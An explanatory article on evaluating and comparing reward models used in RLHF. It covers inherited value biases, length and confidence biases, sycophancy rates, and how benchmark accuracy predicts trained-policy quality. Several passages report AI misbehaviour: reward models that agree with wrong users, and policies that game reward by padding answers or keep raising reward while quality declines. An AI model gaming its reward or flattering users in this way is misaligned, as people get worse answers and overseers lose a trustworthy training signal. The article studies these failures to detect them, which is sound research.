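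The same group tested the idea properly in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. They replaced their own impressions with a validated list of 263 words related to either *agency* (individual goals and success) or *communion* (relationships with others). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. Both differences reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, so a general tendency to score certain words highly can't explain them.

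The effect size was between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings follow bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would beat a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. On average, the top ten answers of the Gemma-based models included five communion words, such as "love", and no agency words, such as "freedom". The top ten answers of the Llama-based models also included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3.

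This test used new prompts and an independent word list, but the same ten reward models, including the two that had suggested the idea. Only four of the ten were built on Gemma. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the difference in the language models underneath. For each word, they compared its probability p under a Gemma model with its probability q under a Llama model:

score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

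The first factor keeps the score close to zero for words that neither model would write. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, with models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The difference therefore existed before reward model training.

Finally, they trained new reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed, and stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. The source of the data made little difference. In an exploratory test with a third base model, Qwen, its gap with the other two did not close even after 100,000 pairs.

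Two published reward models still had a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, and it may also preserve the base model's values. The "LOVE" and "freedom" models belong to the same series, so the original example may have been an unusually clear case.

There is now strong evidence that the base model matters for one-word answers at least, but its effect on longer answers is less clear. An inherited preference for communion words might have little influence on a choice between two explanations of photosynthesis. Answers of up to nine tokens, found by an automated search, showed similar patterns. This is some evidence that the effect extends beyond single words, though these answers are still much shorter than an ordinary reply. A developer could test the effect on full answers by rewriting them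 to stress either independence or relationships, then scoring both versions with each reward model.

### Length, agreement and confidence in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured several suspected biases using questions with known answers. It tested three models from the Skywork V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older model built on DeBERTa.

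The test for length bias used school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a right answer and a padded version of the right answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the right answers 171 and the padded versions 477. A model without a length bias should score the right answer above the wrong one equally often whether or not the right answer is padded. All five models had a significant bias. The DeBERTa model favoured the padded answers, while several newer models penalised them and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

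This gives some support to the idea that Skywork V2 models lost comparisons in the PMDC competition because they prefer short answers. But that description is too simple for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores on RewardBench 2 still rose with length (rank correlation 0.267). The model can penalise padding in maths and give higher scores to longer answers elsewhere, perhaps because the longer ones are often better.

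To test the effect of confidence, Fein and colleagues added a phrase expressing doubt to the start of some answers. When the right answer contained the phrase, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer stated with doubt, although doubt would have been appropriate.

The test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table covers only questions each model got right without a suggestion.

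| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

The DeBERTa model has the highest rate of agreement with wrong users, but sycophancy may not be the main reason. Even a correct suggestion lowered its accuracy from 100% to 60%, so any suggestion seems to make it less accurate. The Allen Institute model is a clearer case of sycophancy, since it agrees with nearly every correct suggestion and more than half of the wrong ones. Each model's rate also comes from a different set of questions, so it would be better to compare two models only on questions that both get right without a suggestion.

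Fein and colleagues also tried changing the models instead of the text. They averaged a model's internal vectors for padded answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and scaled the result to get a direction p with length 1. They then removed that direction from each internal vector h before the model computed a score:

new h = h − (p · h) p

This edit reduced the biases about length and doubt, while average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed within a point of its original 70.1%. For sycophancy, the same kind of edit could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without drawbacks such as less agreement with users who were right. Sycophancy is probably hard to separate from useful information, so some biases that a comparison reveals may have no simple correction.

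### Different preferences or different ability

Two models can disagree because they value different things or because one of them is worse at the task. Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, separate these cases for programs that drive a simulated car. One program merges behind another vehicle because it is cautious, while the other speeds up and merges in front. They count a disagreement as a difference in preference if it meets three conditions:

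- both programs are confident in their choice of action;
- they give similar values to the situation they are in;
- after each has followed its own plan for a few steps, they give similar values to where they have ended up.

If one program gives its own result a much lower rating, it probably lacks ability. But because each program rates itself, a bad driver that overrates its position could still pass this test.

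Only the confidence condition carries over easily to reward models, because their scores have no common zero and no later steps follow. Pairs with a checkable answer can do the rest of the work:

| Answers in the pair | What a disagreement suggests |
|---|---|
| One right, one wrong, similar in style | One model has made an error |
| Both right, different in style | The models have different preferences, if both margins are clear |
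| Right but long, wrong but short | One model lets style outweigh correctness, or can't tell which answer is right |

The last row needs a follow-up test in which both answers are the same length. If the model then scores the right answer higher, it can distinguish them, and style was probably the problem.

Without this separation, a difference in ability can look like a preference. Suppose neither model responds to length, X is right on 58% of the disagreements, and the shorter answer is right in 80% of them. X will prefer the shorter answer 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 55% of the time. In a large pool, this pattern would easily pass the split-half test. Among pairs in which both answers are right, the rate should fall to about 50%.

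Checkable answers exist mainly for maths, code and factual questions. For questions such as how cautious to be about medical advice, a developer has to ask people and accept that some differences will remain ambiguous.

### From fixed pairs to trained policies

A real difference between two reward models may still make little difference to the policies trained with them. Malik and colleagues tested RLHF with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method. Scores on their benchmark were a much better guide to best-of-n results than to RLHF results.

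Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied the question in a setting where they knew the "true" preferences. They trained ten reward models on the same data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn served as the truth, with the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. Accuracy here is therefore the share of pairs on which two reward models agree, or one minus their disagreement rate.

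They then optimised a policy for each model and measured how much of the possible improvement the imperfect copy delivered:

share of improvement = (score after using the copy − starting score) / (score after using the true model − starting score)

The true model supplies all the scores. If the policy starts at 2 and reaches 6 with the true model but 5 with the copy, the copy produced 3 of the 4 points of improvement, a share of 0.75. The rank correlation between this share and accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. So reward models that agree more often tend to produce more similar results, but copies with about the same accuracy sometimes led to quite different shares. These reward models differed mainly in how many random label errors they had learned from, while real ones differ in more systematic ways, which may be harder to predict.

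Newer results are mostly less encouraging. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models that judge answers in words, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which score about equally on three reward model benchmarks. Each provided the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and that reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

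*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, the highest of the three benchmarks it compares. All the published rank correlations are odd multiples of 1/35, which is consistent with a comparison of six reward models. With so few models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study can't show whether the true relationship is weak or strong.

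Some errors also harm training more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that weight each error by this harm. These usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Why training moves beyond the pool

During training, a reward model scores whatever the policy currently writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on a benchmark can mislead when the policy's answers differ substantially from the benchmark's. Training tends to create such a difference, because it makes high-scoring answers more common. In the standard theory, the trained policy's probability for an answer y is

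new probability = old probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where β controls how strongly training follows the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 from the original policy ends with an invented reference. Models A and B agree on everything else, but B scores these answers 8 points higher than the others while A scores them lower. With β = 1, and equal scores for all other answers, training with B raises their share from 0.1% to

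0.001 × e⁸ / (0.001 × e⁸ + 0.999) = 75%

Yet only about 0.2% of random pairs from the original policy contain such an answer, so the disagreement rate is at most 0.2% and a small selection would almost certainly miss the problem. Best-of-16 can't do nearly as much damage as training. The chance that at least one of 16 answers has an invented reference is 1.6%, so even B can't choose such an answer more often than that. This is one reason why fixed pairs predict best-of-n results better than training results.

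The findings of Wen and colleagues fit this explanation. The most informative pairs for best-of-n were those whose better answer was of middling quality, while for PPO they were those whose better answer was near the top, where a trained policy's answers end up. A developer can therefore add high-scoring answers to the pool, including some from a partly trained policy.

Continued training can also make a policy worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how the reward model's score typically keeps rising, while quality as people would judge it improves at first and then often declines. Averages can hide the start of this decline. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that average rewards miss differences among the highest-scoring answers, which influence training most, so it compares the whole distributions of two models' rewards,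 using the same maximum mean discrepancy that MMD-critic uses to choose prototypes.

### When a reward model without a bias amplifies one

A bias in a trained policy doesn't show that its reward model has the same bias. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". When GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each prompt, those with the word had an average rank of 1.73, and those without it had an average rank of 2.59.

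They then used four published reward models to choose among this policy's answers. In pairs with similar content, all four consistently scored the answer *without* "AI" higher. But when the models picked the best of up to 16 answers, the share of picked answers containing "AI" rose with the number of candidates, because the models favored higher-quality answers and those contained the word more often.

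A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose a policy uses the word in 20% of its answers. Of these, 80% are good, compared with 30% of the answers without it. A reward model that ignores the word and picks a good answer at random will choose one with the word

0.2 × 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 40% of the time

The word becomes twice as common although the reward model gives it no credit.

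The effect depends on how the word "AI" relates to answer quality. Hahm and colleagues also trained reward models on the policy's own answers. When answers with "AI" were only slightly better than those without it, choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share containing the word from 11.0% to 33.2%. The share did not rise when the quality was about the same.

A reward model can also learn the bias and pass it on to the policies it trains. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on the biased preference data, then used them to train two ordinary policies that did not associate "AI" with quality. The share of answers using the word rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.

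Hahm and colleagues built the link on purpose, so this shows only what can happen, and they leave open whether the link arises in normal training. Milder versions seem plausible. If a policy's longer answers are also more accurate, training it with a reward model that rewards only accuracy will make its answers longer. So if policies trained with X and Y both become wordier, that is weak evidence that either reward model rewards length. Rewriting the policies' answers to change only their length would provide better evidence.

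### Choosing and training with each model

The most direct way to find out whether a difference matters is to use both models and compare the results. Best-of-n is the cheaper version. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 500 new prompts, and each reward model picks one. Suppose the models pick the same answer on 200 prompts. People compare the two picks on the other 300, without knowing which model chose which, and prefer X's pick on 165:

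lead for X = (165 − 135) / 500 = 6 percentage points

The 95% interval is about ±7 points, so X could still be slightly worse. The same picks also test the suspicion that X penalizes length. If it does, its picks should be shorter than Y's and shorter than the average of all 16 answers.

A developer who plans to use RLHF should then train the policy they intend to improve with each reward model, using the same starting policy, prompts and settings. They should do at least two training runs per reward model, since runs differ by chance. If answers average 150 and 190 words in two runs with X, and 170 and 210 in two runs with Y, the average difference of 20 words between the reward models is smaller than the 40-word difference between runs with the same reward model.

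*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, then used each to train the same starting policy with the same recipe. The largest reward model produced the best results on ArenaHard, a test of general chat quality. The policy trained with the smallest tended to raise its reward by making answers longer, while lengths were much more stable with the largest. The policy trained with the 72-billion-parameter model was also about 3% more accurate on a maths competition, but the choice of reward model changed results on code by less than 1%. A reward model with a higher RewardBench score did not always produce a better policy.

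The comparison should cover several points during training, because one policy may peak early and then decline. It should also measure the suspected pattern separately from overall quality. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots trained with visual reward models, reports a case where the robots succeeded at their task more often while one specific kind of failure became more common. An overall preference test between two language models could miss a similar change. If the selected examples suggested that X penalises expressions of doubt, the developer should ask both trained policies questions they often get wrong and count how often each policy's answers express doubt.
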